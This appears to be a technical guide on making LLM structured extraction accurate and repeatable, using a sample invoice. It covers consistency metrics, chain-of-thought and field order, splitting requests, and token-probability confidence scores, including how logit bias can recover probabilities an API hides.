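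OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests on the old and the new model before switching. Comparing only average accuracy can miss changes in individual answers. On the medical exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell by only 4.2 points between March and June, but 12.2% of its answers changed, because the June version corrected some old errors and made new ones.

Running the old model twice also helps show how many differences are due to chance. Chen and colleagues did this with GPT-3.5 on opinion questions. Two runs of the March version differed on 2.8% of answers and two runs of the June version on 7.0%, while 27% of answers changed between the versions, far more than chance would explain.

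### Comparing two records

All these tests need a rule for when two records are the same. Comparing the raw text is too strict, since JSON does not care about the order of keys and 1200.00 is the same number as 1200. A program should parse both records first. It can then check whether they match exactly or count the fields that agree. Here the correct Northgate record is compared with four others:

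| Difference in the other record | Same text | Same after parsing | Fields that agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keys in a different order | No | Yes | 5 of 5 |
| Supplier is "Northgate Supplies Limited" | No | No | 4 of 5 |
| Date is 4 March | No | No | 4 of 5 |
| Date is 4 March and total is 1000.00 | No | No | 3 of 5 |

With more than two runs, a program can compare every pair. If six of ten runs return April and four return March, 21 of the 45 pairs (47%) agree on the date, 15 on April and 6 on March. *CallNavi, A Challenge and Empirical Study on LLM Function Calling and Routing* (2025) proposes a score for whole outputs that rises with the gap in frequency between the two most common outputs and is zero if they tie.

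Counting fields treats a harmless "Limited" and a wrong date alike. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *STED and Consistency Scoring*, tried to solve this with a measure called STED (semantic tree edit distance). It treats each record as a tree, with the fields as branches, and calculates how much editing would turn one tree into the other. At each level it finds the cheapest way to pair up the entries, so their order doesn't matter. It compares numbers exactly but compares names and text by meaning, using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The score for two trees is

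$$\text{STED} = 1 - \min\left(1,\ \frac{d + 0.1\,\Delta}{n}\right)$$

where $d$ is the total cost of the paired entries, $\Delta$ is the difference in the number of entries and $n$ is the larger of the two numbers. A score of 1 means the records are equivalent.

Wang and colleagues, who work at Amazon Web Services, altered 75 JSON records in controlled ways and compared STED with three existing measures. BERTScore compares texts by meaning, DeepDiff lists differences by fixed rules, and plain tree edit distance ignores meaning:

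| Change to the record | STED | BERTScore | DeepDiff | Plain tree edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All fields renamed, same meaning | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| Fields moved into nested groups | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.51 |
| Nested groups flattened | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.00 |
| Values reworded, same meaning | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Values changed in meaning | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

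STED is clearly the best of the four at spotting a changed structure while tolerating new field names, but it is much weaker on values. Records with changed meanings score 0.95 on average, which is higher than records with only renamed fields and just 0.03 below records with harmless rewording. Scores vary too much within each group for a threshold to reliably separate changed meanings from harmless rewording, although Wang and colleagues suggest that one could. Names and nesting hardly vary under schema enforcement, so it already prevents the errors that STED detects best.

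The Northgate record shows two further weaknesses. Its date is a string, and the embeddings of 2026-04-03 and 2026-03-04 may be nearly the same. A missing field can also have little effect on the score. If $d$ covers only fields that both records have, leaving out the purchase order number lowers the score only to 1 − 0.1/5 = 0.98.

For repeated runs, Wang and colleagues turn the similarities into a consistency score:

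$$\text{consistency} = \left(\frac{1}{1 + 2\hat\sigma}\right)^{20}$$

Here $\hat\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the similarities, divided by its largest possible value. The power of 20 makes the score fall steeply as $\hat\sigma$ rises, from 0.67 at $\hat\sigma = 0.01$ to 0.15 at $\hat\sigma = 0.05$. Because the formula uses the spread of the similarities and not their level, ten records that all differed from one another by the same amount would get a perfect 1.

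They applied the score to six models, with ten runs per record at each of nine temperatures. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's structure score was 1.00 up to a temperature of 0.8 and 0.99 at 0.9. Its content score fell from 0.57 at 0.1 to 0.41 at 0.9, and Llama 3.3 70B's content score fell from 0.39 to 0.22. Some tasks asked for quiz questions, where a different question on each run is acceptable, so these figures probably overstate how much a model would vary when copying values from an invoice.

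*Object Aligner* (2026), which presents a competing measure, points out that STED has no per-field settings and returns a single number. Both are serious drawbacks for an invoice, because the buyer needs to know which field changed. Counting agreement field by field, with the same matching rules as for value accuracy, is simpler and more useful.

### Ten matching answers can all be wrong

These measures don't compare the output with the correct record, so they can't detect an error that every run repeats, such as returning Northgate's subtotal as the total due. If the model assigns the subtotal a probability of 0.98, there is an 82% chance that all ten runs return it.

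The June version of GPT-4 had this kind of bias. It called nearly every number composite, so it was right about almost all the composites and wrong about 98% of the primes.

Lower temperatures make such errors more consistent. If a model gives March a probability of 0.55 and April, the correct month, 0.45, sampling at a temperature of 1 dates the invoice correctly in 45% of runs. At a temperature of 0, ignoring rounding effects, every run returns the wrong date, 4 March.

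## Reasoning steps and smaller requests

Repeating a request cannot correct an error that the model makes every time. To correct such an error, a user has to change how the model arrives at the value. One way is chain-of-thought, where the model writes out intermediate reasoning before its answer. Another is decomposition, which splits one extraction into several smaller requests.

Jason Wei and colleagues introduced chain-of-thought prompting in 2022 and found large gains on arithmetic, common-sense and symbolic problems. Similar gains in extraction are most plausible for fields that require comparison or inference, such as Northgate's total and date.

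### The total and the date with written reasoning

A model chooses each token based on the document and everything it has written so far. Without written reasoning, a model that has written `"total_due": 1` has to pick the next digit immediately, "2" for 1200.00 or "0" for the subtotal, 1000.00. Any comparison of the amounts has to happen within the computation for that one token.

With chain-of-thought, the model might first write this:

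> The invoice lists a subtotal of 1,000.00, VAT of 200.00 and a total due of 1,200.00. 1,000.00 + 200.00 = 1,200.00, so the total due includes VAT. The date is written as 03/04/2026. "Ltd" and "VAT" suggest a British supplier, and British dates put the day first, so the date is 3 April 2026.

These sentences then become part of the input for generating every later token. When the model reaches the total, the text just before it contains the three amounts, their labels and a sum that confirms which amount is the total. For the date, the model has replaced a hard question (which month is this?) with two easier ones (where is the supplier, and how do people there write dates?).

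The probability of a value now depends on where the reasoning leads. If $r$ stands for a conclusion the reasoning can reach, then

$$P(\text{April}) = \sum_r P(r)\,P(\text{April} \mid r)$$

Suppose the model concludes 90% of the time that the supplier is British and 10% of the time that it is American:

| Conclusion | Probability | Probability of April after it | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| British, day first | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.891 |
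| American, month first | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.002 |

April then has a probability of about 0.89, compared with 0.73 in the earlier example without reasoning. Two runs agree on the date 81% of the time instead of 61%.

However, runs can agree more often without becoming more accurate. If the model concluded 90% of the time that the supplier was American, two runs would still agree 79% of the time, but only 12% of runs would return April. Written reasoning tends to make the final step nearly certain, even when the conclusion before it is wrong. An experiment therefore has to measure both accuracy and repeatability to show whether reasoning improves each.

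A prompt can name the reasoning steps instead of just telling the model to "think step by step". The chain-of-thought prompt in *Scaling Open-Weight Large Language Models for Hydropower Regulatory Information Extraction* (2025) has six steps. The model identifies the type of document, then looks for basic project details, water flows, physical structures, power generation and environmental issues, before filling in 17 fields. For an invoice, the steps could be to list every amount with its label, find evidence of the supplier's country and look for an order number.

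*Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction* (2026), on hospital discharge summaries, includes a stricter version in which the model first quotes the relevant passages for each field and then fills in the record from those quotes. The study compares this prompt with two others by how well their records agree, which tests consistency across prompts, not accuracy.

### Why the reasoning has to come first

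The reasoning can go inside the record, as an extra field, but it helps only if it comes before the value it supports. This part of a schema does that for the date and the total:

```json
"date_evidence": {
  "type": "string",
  "description": "The date as printed, and what shows the order of day and month"
},
"date": {"type": "string", "format": "date"},
"amounts": {
  "type": "string",
  "description": "Each amount on the invoice, with its label"
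},
"total_due": {"type": "number"}
```

If `date` came first, the model might write 2026-03-04 and then explain that the supplier puts the month first. The explanation would look like a reason for the date but could not have influenced it, because the model does not change tokens it has already written. The model would be more likely to justify the wrong date than to correct it. GPT-3.5 Turbo had this problem in Tam and colleagues' tests of JSON mode. With Anthropic's API, the evidence and value fields should both be required so that the evidence stays first.

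On recent Claude models, a field for the full reasoning can also trigger a refusal. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, other common causes are a scratchpad section to fill in before the answer and a request for the reasoning verbatim or in full. Such wording can also be in a system prompt or tool description, where a team may not think to look.

Anthropic charges for these refusals even when they arrive before any output. It recommends no fallback model for them, so the user has to change the prompt instead of resending it. A prompt can still ask for a short explanation or for the evidence behind a result, as with the two evidence fields above, but a few test requests are worthwhile before a large run.

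According to Anthropic, models with built-in reasoning generate their thinking before the response and use it to produce the final answer. Anthropic does not apply the schema's grammar to the thinking, so the model can reason in ordinary text and still return a valid record. Field order therefore matters most for models that have no built-in reasoning or run with it turned off.

An evidence field is useful even when the model has already reasoned, because a program can check whether the quoted text appears in the document, and a reviewer can find it quickly. But a correct value can still come with the wrong quote. In *RegExtract*, Circi, Lionti and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o extract values from US state regulations on PFAS (long-lasting industrial chemicals), each with the passage that supports it. When they split the schema between separate prompts, the values were as accurate as before,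 but the supporting passages matched the correct ones less well. They suggest the model may sometimes have found the right value from the wrong passage.

### Reasoning in one request and formatting in another

A user can also split the two jobs into separate requests. The first contains the invoice and a list of the fields, and the model works through the fields in plain text without a schema. The second contains that text and the schema, and the model only has to put the text into the schema's format.

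The second request adds little to the cost if the document is long, because it contains only the analysis. A smaller, cheaper model can usually handle the conversion. Using two requests suits models that lose accuracy when they reason and format at once. It also gets around Anthropic's ban on combining citations with schema enforcement, since the first request can use citations and the second the schema.

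The conversion can introduce its own errors. If the analysis ends with "3 April or possibly 4 March", the second model has to pick a date without access to the invoice. If the analysis never mentions a purchase order number, the second model cannot distinguish a number that is absent from the invoice from one that the first model left out. The first prompt should therefore require a conclusion for every field, even if that conclusion is "not on the invoice". A program can then check that each value in the record appears in the analysis, allowing for differences in date and number formats.

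### How much an instruction to reason still adds

Asking models for reasoning has become less useful as they have started to reason by default. *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) measured accuracy and variation between runs. In models without built-in reasoning, asking for reasoning raised average accuracy slightly but made answers more variable, so the models sometimes got questions wrong that they otherwise got right. Reasoning models gained little or nothing in accuracy and took longer to answer.

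The size of the gain depends heavily on the comparison. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, looked at 20 published comparisons and found that in 16 of them nothing had stopped the model from reasoning in its supposedly direct answer. They then tested 36 models on maths, logic and reading questions in three ways:

- **Chain-of-thought:** the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning.
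- **Requested answer:** the prompt asked for the final answer only, without any working.
- **Forced answer:** the researchers wrote the beginning of the answer themselves and cut the model off after at most 16 tokens on most tests.

The most accurate model was Qwen4-Max, a commercial model run with its reasoning mode off. On competition maths, chain-of-thought improved its accuracy by 2.7 points over asking for only the result and by 16.0 points over forcing it to give only the result. The two gains differed mostly because the model still wrote long answers to 79% of the questions when asked for only the result.

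Requesting only a JSON record with reasoning turned off is closer to the forced answer, because the model must write the first digit right after `"total_due": ` with no room to work anything out in between. An evidence field could help such a user more than the usual comparisons suggest.

Examples that show only answers may have a similar effect. Ariel and colleagues found that showing models five school arithmetic questions with only their answers cut the share of long replies from 43.7% to 4.0%. Average accuracy on requested answers fell by 5.67 points. Extraction prompts often contain finished example records, which also present answers without working. Adding a short evidence field to each example might offset this effect.

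These results come mainly from maths and logic. The test most similar to extraction was HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages. Its median gain from chain-of-thought was only 0.7 points. All the gains are in accuracy. The figures are averages over many wordings of the prompt, which makes them more dependable, but they do not measure whether the same request returns the same answer twice.

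Users can no longer turn reasoning off on flagship models, so comparing low and high reasoning effort on a sample of checked invoices is now more useful than adding "think step by step" to the prompt.

### Reasoning and extraction accuracy

Results on extraction itself are mixed. *Structured dataset of reported cloud seeding activities in the United States (2000-2025)* (2025) tried three prompts with o4-mini, a reasoning model, on a sample of 50:

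| Prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Concise instructions | 44.00% |
| Detailed instructions with worked examples for each field | 93.67% |
| Chain-of-thought | 95.00% |

The paper's results show that detailed instructions account for nearly all of the improvement in extraction, although it concludes that explicit reasoning steps can substantially improve it. The concise prompt did badly because the model left out many values, which the paper attributes to the lack of guidance and examples for each field. Adding reasoning steps to the detailed instructions gained only another 1.33 points, which could easily be chance on a sample of 50.

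*Expert-Grounded Automatic Prompt Engineering for Extracting Lattice Constants of High-Entropy Alloys* (2025) found that extended reasoning did not further improve Claude 4.5 Sonnet's results once the prompt was good. It warns that models with stronger reasoning may read too much into indirect information. In *Supervised Fine Tuning of Large Language Models* (2025), which extracted facts about historical figures from Hunan, China, turning on reasoning made a small model, Qwen3-8B, less accurate. The paper attributes this to the model drawing on its own knowledge and adding relationships and properties that were not in the source. Similarly, a model processing an invoice could reason that a large buyer always issues purchase order numbers and supply one that isn't on the invoice.

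Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding*, ran by far the largest test, with 95 models and 87 tasks on medical texts in nine languages. The tasks include finding names and events, as well as classification, question answering and summarising. One prompt asked for only the final answer and the other also asked for step-by-step reasoning. Scores fell with reasoning for 82 of the 95 models. These are some of the averages, out of 100:

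| Model | Final answer only | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.8 | 43.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44.2 | 42.1 |
| GPT-4o | 44.2 | 40.7 |
| Qwen3 32B, thinking mode | 41.0 | 34.5 |
| Qwen3 4B Instruct | 34.1 | 36.2 |

Under both prompts, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 in thinking mode reason before answering. For them, the instruction was a request for a second round of reasoning, and it lowered the score.

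The loss grew with the length of the reasoning. For GPT-4o, it rose from roughly 5 points in the tenth of items with the shortest reasoning to 15 points in the tenth with the longest, while its direct answers to the same items declined much less. Losses were smaller when the reasoning stayed close to the medical terms in the source. Numbers, units and abbreviations were unusually common in the reasoning behind wrong answers. This is a concern for invoices, though it doesn't prove that those elements caused the errors.

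The study measured accuracy at a temperature of 0 and did not measure agreement between runs. Its averages also mix extraction with different tasks, so the effect on extraction alone could be larger or smaller. Unusable replies may explain part of the loss, since one analysis had to leave out models that returned valid answers less than 90% of the time when reasoning. The instruction was also generic. A prompt that asks for the printed date and the evidence for its format keeps the model much closer to the document than "solve it step by step" does.

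The evidence best supports short, specific reasoning for the fields that need it, such as Northgate's date and total. The model only has to copy the invoice number, so extra text about it adds cost and another chance of error.

### One request per field

Decomposition extends this idea by giving each step its own request. Zhou and colleagues' least-to-most prompting (2023) solves the parts of a problem in order and uses each answer in solving the next part. Khot and colleagues' decomposed prompting (2023) uses a separate prompt for each subtask. In extraction, a program can divide the fields, the document or the items to find among separate requests.

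The simplest way to split a request is to prompt for one field at a time. Each prompt can then contain detailed instructions for that field, and the program can retry a failed field without changing the others. But the model fills in each field separately, so the values may contradict each other.

*Joint Extraction Matters* (Loem and Hosaka, 2025) compared requesting each field separately with requesting all fields at once, using images of receipts and forms. It counted a document as correct only if every field was right. With all fields in one request, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 0.96 to 0.98 and from 0.97 to 0.98 on two sets of receipts, and from 0.79 to 0.97 on forms. Llama 3.2 11B's accuracy rose from 0.40 to 0.71 on the first set of receipts.

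In one of their examples, the Northgate error, a receipt had a subtotal of 43.636, tax of 4.364, a total of 48.000 and a cash payment of 50.000. Separate requests for the subtotal, the total and the cash payment each returned 43.636, while a single request returned all three values correctly.

To test why, they measured how well two other fields predict a given field with a linear formula. An $R^2$ of 1 means that they predict it perfectly, and 0 means not at all. They then asked for the field alone and together with the other two:

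| Field | Requested with | $R^2$ | Llama 3.2 11B: alone | Llama 3.2 11B: together | Qwen2-VL 2B: alone | Qwen2-VL 2B: together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax | Subtotal, total | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Tax | Change, menu types | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Cash | Total, change | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| Cash | Change, menu types | 0.02 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.60 |

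Including related fields in the same request helped, but including unrelated ones did not, which is good evidence for grouping fields by how they depend on one another. For Northgate, the subtotal, VAT and total belong in one request, and so do the supplier's address and the date.

Part of the gain may have come from chain-of-thought as well as from seeing the fields together, because Llama often wrote out calculations before its answers in the joint requests. Some of those calculations were risky. For one receipt, the model calculated the tax by multiplying the total by a rate of 10%. On Northgate's invoice, the same method would give 20% of the 1,200.00 total, or 240.00, but the VAT is 200.00.

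A team that uses separate requests can still check the results against one another. For example, a subtotal of 1000.00, VAT of 200.00 and a total of 1000.00 cannot all be right. The check takes almost no effort, but it doesn't show which field is wrong.

Circi and colleagues tested larger groups of fields. Their schema has six fields about each document, such as its title and status, and eight about each regulation in it. Asking for the two groups separately took about 36 seconds per document if the requests ran one after the other, and a single request took 27 seconds. The accuracy of the regulation values did not change. The comparison is slightly biased towards the split version, because the averages leave out documents with invalid output and the separate regulation prompt produced valid output for only 16 of the 20 documents.

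Splitting the document fields further, into one request each, helped with some fields, such as status, but had no clear overall advantage. The researchers observed that most fields need more context than a single-field prompt provides. Prompts with examples for each field gave the most accurate values, so better instructions again improved accuracy more than extra requests did. Like Loem and Hosaka's study, this one measured accuracy, not agreement between runs.

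Separate requests also multiply the cost, since each one normally includes the whole document. Eight requests about a 60,000-token contract use 480,000 input tokens instead of 60,000. Providers offer prompt caching, which makes it cheaper to reuse the same opening text, but Anthropic discards the cache for a conversation when the output schema changes, so a team that sends a different schema with each request cannot count on the discount. Using more requests also makes it more likely that at least one will fail. If each request succeeds 99.5% of the time, all eight succeed only 96% of the time.

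A team may still have to split a schema because the provider rejects it. Zhang and colleagues report that seven systems in their benchmark had F1 scores below 50 on large schemas, largely because the schemas were rejected and the systems returned nothing. Smaller schemas that the provider accepts would at least produce some values. Under Anthropic's limit of 16 nullable fields per request, a schema with 40 would need at least three requests.

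### One request per section

For long documents, a program can send the model one section at a time with the full schema, then merge the results. This is meant to reduce omissions, the main error on documents of more than 50 pages in the same benchmark.

*Indexing Long Documents for LLM-Based Analysis* (2026) describes a typical method that splits the text into chunks of about 30,000 characters. Each chunk overlaps the next by 2,000 characters, so that a passage cut off at the edge of one chunk appears in full in the neighboring one. The model fills in the schema for each chunk, and the program adds the results to a running record. The program keeps the first non-empty value for each field, and if a later chunk gives a different value, it keeps both.

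Splitting a document into chunks adds less cost than sending one request per field. A 300,000-character document needs 11 chunks totaling about 320,000 characters, only 7% more than the document. However, every request must also include the instructions and the schema.

Merging the results is harder. Suppose page 3 of a contract sets a monthly fee of 4,000 and an amendment on page 60 raises it to 4,500. Each value is correct for its own section. A program that keeps only the first value returns an outdated fee. Keeping both exposes the conflict, but someone still has to resolve it. A final request containing both passages could settle many such cases, because the model could then identify which passage amends the other.

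Splitting a document into sections can also remove context that a single request would include. A later page may refer only to "the Supplier", whose name is on page 1. An item in the overlap between sections may appear twice in the merged list, and removing duplicates by value could delete one of two genuine purchases of the same product on the same day. It is safer to record each item's position in the document and remove only repeated entries from the same position.

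Zhang and colleagues suggest that the main difficulty with long lists is keeping rows separate and matching each cell to the right row across page breaks and repeated regions, rather than finding individual values. Cutting a table in the middle of a row makes this harder. A program can reduce the risk of mixing up rows by cutting between them and repeating the column headings at the top of each chunk.

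### ChatIE: finding the types first

A third approach is to ask the model which items a text contains and then ask for their details. *ChatIE* (Wei, Cui and colleagues, 2023; a different group from Jason Wei's) made this one of the best-known early methods for extraction with ChatGPT.

In the first stage, ChatGPT receives a sentence and a list of possible types, such as kinds of relation, and returns those that occur in the sentence, or "NONE" if there are none. In the second stage, the program sends ChatGPT a prepared question about each type found and combines the answers into structured data. If an item has several attributes, the program sends further questions that build on the earlier answers.

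One test sentence gives the salaries of four Google executives. The first stage finds one type of relation, between a person and a company. The second stage then returns all four executives, each paired with Google. For an invoice without a purchase order number, the first stage would identify which fields are present, and the second would extract only the supplier, invoice number, date and total.

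These are the F1 scores with a single request and with two stages:

| Task | Dataset | One request | Two stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names and their relations, Chinese | DuIE2.0 | 10.7 | 70.9 |
| Names and their relations, English | NYT11-HRL | 7.4 | 37.5 |
| Names, Chinese | MSRA | 53.7 | 55.8 |
| Names, English | conllpp | 49.8 | 52.9 |
| Events, Chinese | DuEE1.0 | 68.7 | 72.0 |
| Events, English | ACE05 | 13.2 | 14.3 |

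The average gain is 16.65 points, but about nine-tenths of it comes from the two relation datasets, and the other four average only 2.4 points. A relation has several parts that depend on one another, and asking for all of them in a single request almost completely failed. Extracting a flat invoice record is more like finding names, where using two stages helped only slightly.

With a dated version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the two-stage score on DuIE2.0 was 50.3 instead of 70.9, still far above the 9.7 from a single request. Both models are long out of date, and newer ones handle complicated requests much better, so the gap between the two methods is probably far smaller now.

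Wei and colleagues also used 100 samples to test five wordings of the question about names, and the F1 score stayed between 43.8 and 45.1. Average accuracy was therefore stable across wordings, but individual answers may still have changed.

### Errors that pass from one stage to the next

An item that the first stage misses never reaches the second. If the first stage finds a share $R_1$ of the items and the second correctly extracts a share $R_2$ of those, the final share is

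$$R = R_1 R_2$$

Suppose an invoice has 20 line items and the first stage finds 18. Even if the second stage makes no mistakes, the record contains only 90% of the items. In ChatIE, missed names made up more than half of the errors on both name datasets and were about twice as common as false ones.

A false item does less damage than a missed one, because the second stage can look for its details, find none and discard it. The first prompt should therefore ask for every possible item, including doubtful ones. A program can also compare the result with other information on the page, for example by checking that the line items add up to the subtotal.

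*From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026) recommends three stages: find the objects, find which of their fields are present, and then fill in the values. It argues that this limits the effect of errors, since a program can retry one wrong value without generating the whole object again. However, retrying a value does not recover an object that the first stage missed. The paper also acknowledges that a single request lets the model use some fields to avoid contradictions in others, which helps most when the schema is simple and flat, as Northgate's is.

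A more recent test on a larger schema found that extra stages did more harm than good. Lu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Can Generative AI Automate Data Extraction for Meta-Analysis?*, extracted 42 fields per experiment from 90 papers on intercropping, the practice of growing two or more crops together. The details of one experiment can be spread over the text, tables and footnotes of a paper. They compared three methods on six open models:

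- **Direct:** one request for all the records in a paper.
- **Staged workflow:** the model tags relevant passages, and a second step builds the records from the tagged text.
- **Multi-agent system:** several agents plan the work, use tools to find evidence, and then produce and refine the records.

The direct method scored highest with all six models on a measure that combines wrong, invented and missing values. Its best mean score was only 0.577 out of 1, so none of the methods was accurate enough to use without checking. Part of its lead came from returning at least one record more often: in 78% of attempts, compared with 73% for the workflow and 65% for the agents. But on papers where all three methods returned a record, it still scored highest with four of the six models.

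To find out why, the researchers read the output for eight papers. The workflow sometimes lost context when it reduced a paper to tagged passages. The agents carried mistakes from their first extraction into later steps. They produced eight records for a paper that had three, fifteen for a paper that had two, and none for two other papers.

Eight papers are too few to establish how common each problem is, and different prompts or stronger closed models might do better with stages. The study measured accuracy rather than repeatability, so a staged method could still be more repeatable. There is reason to doubt this, because each stage adds a point where two runs can diverge, and later stages then work from different input.

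For an invoice with five fields, one request is a sensible starting point. If most errors fall in one group of fields, a team can move that group, with everything it depends on, into a separate request and compare the two versions on documents with known answers. Running each version several times on the same documents would also show whether the split changes how often the records match across runs.

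## Token probabilities and how they are approximated

Token probabilities are the cheapest source of a confidence score for documents that nobody checks by hand, because an API that supports them returns them with the record, without a second request. Most flagship models no longer return them, so people have looked for ways to recover them or to use another model's probabilities instead.

### From tokens to a score for one field

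An API that returns logprobs gives one for every token in the reply, including braces, quotation marks and key names. To score one field, a program can work as follows:

1. Parse the record and note the characters at which the field's value begins and ends.
2. Work out which characters each token covers, and keep the tokens that overlap the value.
3. Drop tokens that contain only JSON punctuation, and combine the probabilities of the others.

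A Python library on PyPI, *llm-structured-confidence*, does this for responses from OpenAI and Gemini models, including values inside nested lists, and averages what is left.

Averaging token probabilities over a whole record, instead of over the tokens of a single value, can hide uncertainty about that value. If one token in a 60-token record has a probability of 0.70 and the others have a probability of 1, the geometric mean for the record is 0.994.

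Suppose a model writes the Northgate date as `20`, `26-`, `04` and `-03`, with probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.70 and 0.99. The doubtful token is the month. There are several ways to combine the four numbers:

| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.70 × 0.99 | 0.67 |
| Geometric mean | Fourth root of the product | 0.91 |
| Minimum | Lowest of the four | 0.70 |

Averaging the logprobs and converting the result back to a probability gives the geometric mean of the token probabilities. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) describes both the sum and the average of the logprobs as common choices. A buyer using the average to approve every field above 0.9 would approve this date, even though the model gave a 30% chance to something other than April.

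The product has a different weakness in that it falls with length. A 12-token supplier name with a probability of 0.98 for each token has a product of 0.78, lower than a one-token currency code at 0.80, even though no token in the name is in much doubt. Setting a separate threshold for each field mostly solves this, since dates are all about the same length, as are most invoice numbers. The minimum is a reasonable alternative for names and addresses.

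Dropping punctuation can also remove the most informative token. After `"purchase_order": `, the model writes either `null` or an opening quotation mark, and that choice determines whether the output reports a purchase order number. If the model gives the quotation mark a probability of 0.40 and then copies the invoice number, INV-2071, into the field with a probability of 0.96, the score is 0.96 without the quotation mark and 0.38 with it. The score for any field that can be null should therefore include the opening quotation mark.

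The token that ends a value can matter in the same way. If the model could either stop after "Northgate Supplies" or continue with "Ltd", the probability of the closing quotation mark reflects that uncertainty.

### Why an exact probability can still mislead

An example in OpenAI's *Using logprobs* shows that a model can assign a very high probability to a doubtful answer. GPT-4o was given a short article about Ada Lovelace and asked to answer "true" or "false" to indicate whether the article contained enough information to answer a given question. One question was about the concepts that Lovelace developed with Charles Babbage, which the article only partly covers. The model answered "true" with a probability of 99.59%.

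The score can be too low when a value can be written in more than one way. If the model gives "Northgate Supplies Ltd" a probability of 0.55 and "Northgate Supplies Limited" 0.40, and the buyer accepts both, the model will return an acceptable name 95% of the time, but the more likely spelling scores only 0.55. The probability of a single word can also be split between several tokens. When GPT-4o mini classified a headline in the same guide, its two most likely tokens both read "Technology", probably with and without a leading space. A program can add up the probabilities of alternatives that mean the same thing, but it is easier to use a schema that permits only one spelling, for example by requiring an ISO date or an enum value.

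Schema enforcement can make the score too high. Suppose the schema requires a currency and permits only GBP and EUR, but the invoice shows no currency and the model would prefer to write null:

| Next value | Model's probability | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| null | 0.950 | 0 |
| GBP | 0.045 | 0.90 |
| EUR | 0.005 | 0.10 |

If the API reports probabilities from after the mask is applied, GBP gets a high probability of 0.90, even though the model assigned little probability to any currency. If it reports them from before the mask, GBP gets 0.045, which is a useful warning. A user can test which applies by asking for the colour of a clear sky and permitting only "red" and "yellow". If the two probabilities add up to about 1, they come from after the mask.

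Reported probabilities can also be hard to reconcile with what a model writes. In *How do logprobs work for chat completion API (for GPT-4.1)*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user found that the model almost always returned "8", although the API gave "8" a probability of less than one in ten million and "7" a higher one. A mask could explain why the numbers were so small, but not why the model kept returning "8". This is only one report, but it is a good reason to compare logprobs with actual outputs before relying on them.

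Reasoning causes the most serious problem for current models. In the earlier example, the model concluded 10% of the time that Northgate was American, and then wrote a March date with a probability of 0.98. That 0.98 measures how firmly the date follows from the reasoning. It leaves out the doubt about the supplier's country, which the model had settled before it reached the date. An evidence field has the same effect when it comes before the value. Its tokens have probabilities too, but these mix doubt about the country with doubt about how to word the sentence. Repeating the whole request and counting the answers does include the doubt about the country.

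Token probabilities are still informative under simpler conditions. *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show* (Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar, 2023) measured how well these probabilities separated right from wrong answers on 12 sets of multiple-choice questions. The average AUROC was 0.72 for OpenAI's text-davinci-003 and 0.74 for Llama 2 70B. That is well above chance, but if one right and one wrong answer are picked at random, the wrong one scores higher about a quarter of the time.

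### Recovering a probability with logit bias

Until early 2024, users could work out probabilities that an API did not show. The method uses logit bias, a setting that adds a chosen number to a token's logit before sampling.

Suppose an API reports only the most likely token, "4" for April, and a user wants the probability $p$ of "3" for March. The user adds a bias $b$ to "3", which pushes it to the top, and the API reports its new probability $q$. The bias multiplies the token's weight in the softmax formula by $e^b$ and leaves all other weights unchanged, so it multiplies the token's odds by the same factor:

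$$\frac{q}{1-q} = e^b\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Solving for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{q}{q + e^b(1-q)}$$

With a bias of 3, $e^b$ is about 20.1. If the API reports $q = 0.88$, the original probability is 0.88 / (0.88 + 20.1 × 0.12), or about 0.27, the same as in the first date example. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) derives a general version of this formula that recovers the probabilities of several tokens per request.

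They also found that the formula is numerically unstable, because a large bias pushes $q$ so close to 1 that $p$ can't be recovered accurately after rounding. With a bias of 10, the March token's $q$ would be 0.99988. If an API rounded this to 0.9999, the user would calculate $p$ as 0.31, and the next value down, 0.9998, would give 0.18. At a bias of 100, $q$ is indistinguishable from 1, so the calculated $p$ is too, whatever its true value.

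Their solution is to compare the token with one that has no bias. If the unbiased token's probability is $r$ in a normal request and $r'$ in the biased one, then

$$p = q\,e^{-b}\,\frac{r}{r'}$$

Giving March a bias of 3 lowers April's probability from 0.73 to 0.12, so $p$ is 0.88 × 0.050 × 0.73 / 0.12, again about 0.27. The formula avoids the instability because it never subtracts $q$ from 1.

Finlayson and colleagues wanted the probability of every token in the vocabulary. For a model with 100,000 tokens and an API that shows five at a time, this would take 25,000 requests per output. If each month is a single token, a buyer who doubts an extracted month can cover all twelve with one normal request and three biased ones.

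*Language Model Inversion* (Morris, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) showed that token probabilities can be recovered from an API that returns only text, as long as it lets the user set a logit bias. At a temperature of 0, the smallest bias added to "3" that makes the model write it instead of "4" is the gap between their logits.

A program can find this bias by doubling it until the answer changes and then repeatedly halving the interval. For the Northgate date, the search might go like this:

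| Bias on "3" | Answer | Gap lies between |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4 | 0.3 and above |
| 0.6 | 4 | 0.6 and above |
| 1.2 | 3 | 0.6 and 1.2 |
| 0.9 | 4 | 0.9 and 1.2 |
| 1.05 | 3 | 0.9 and 1.05 |
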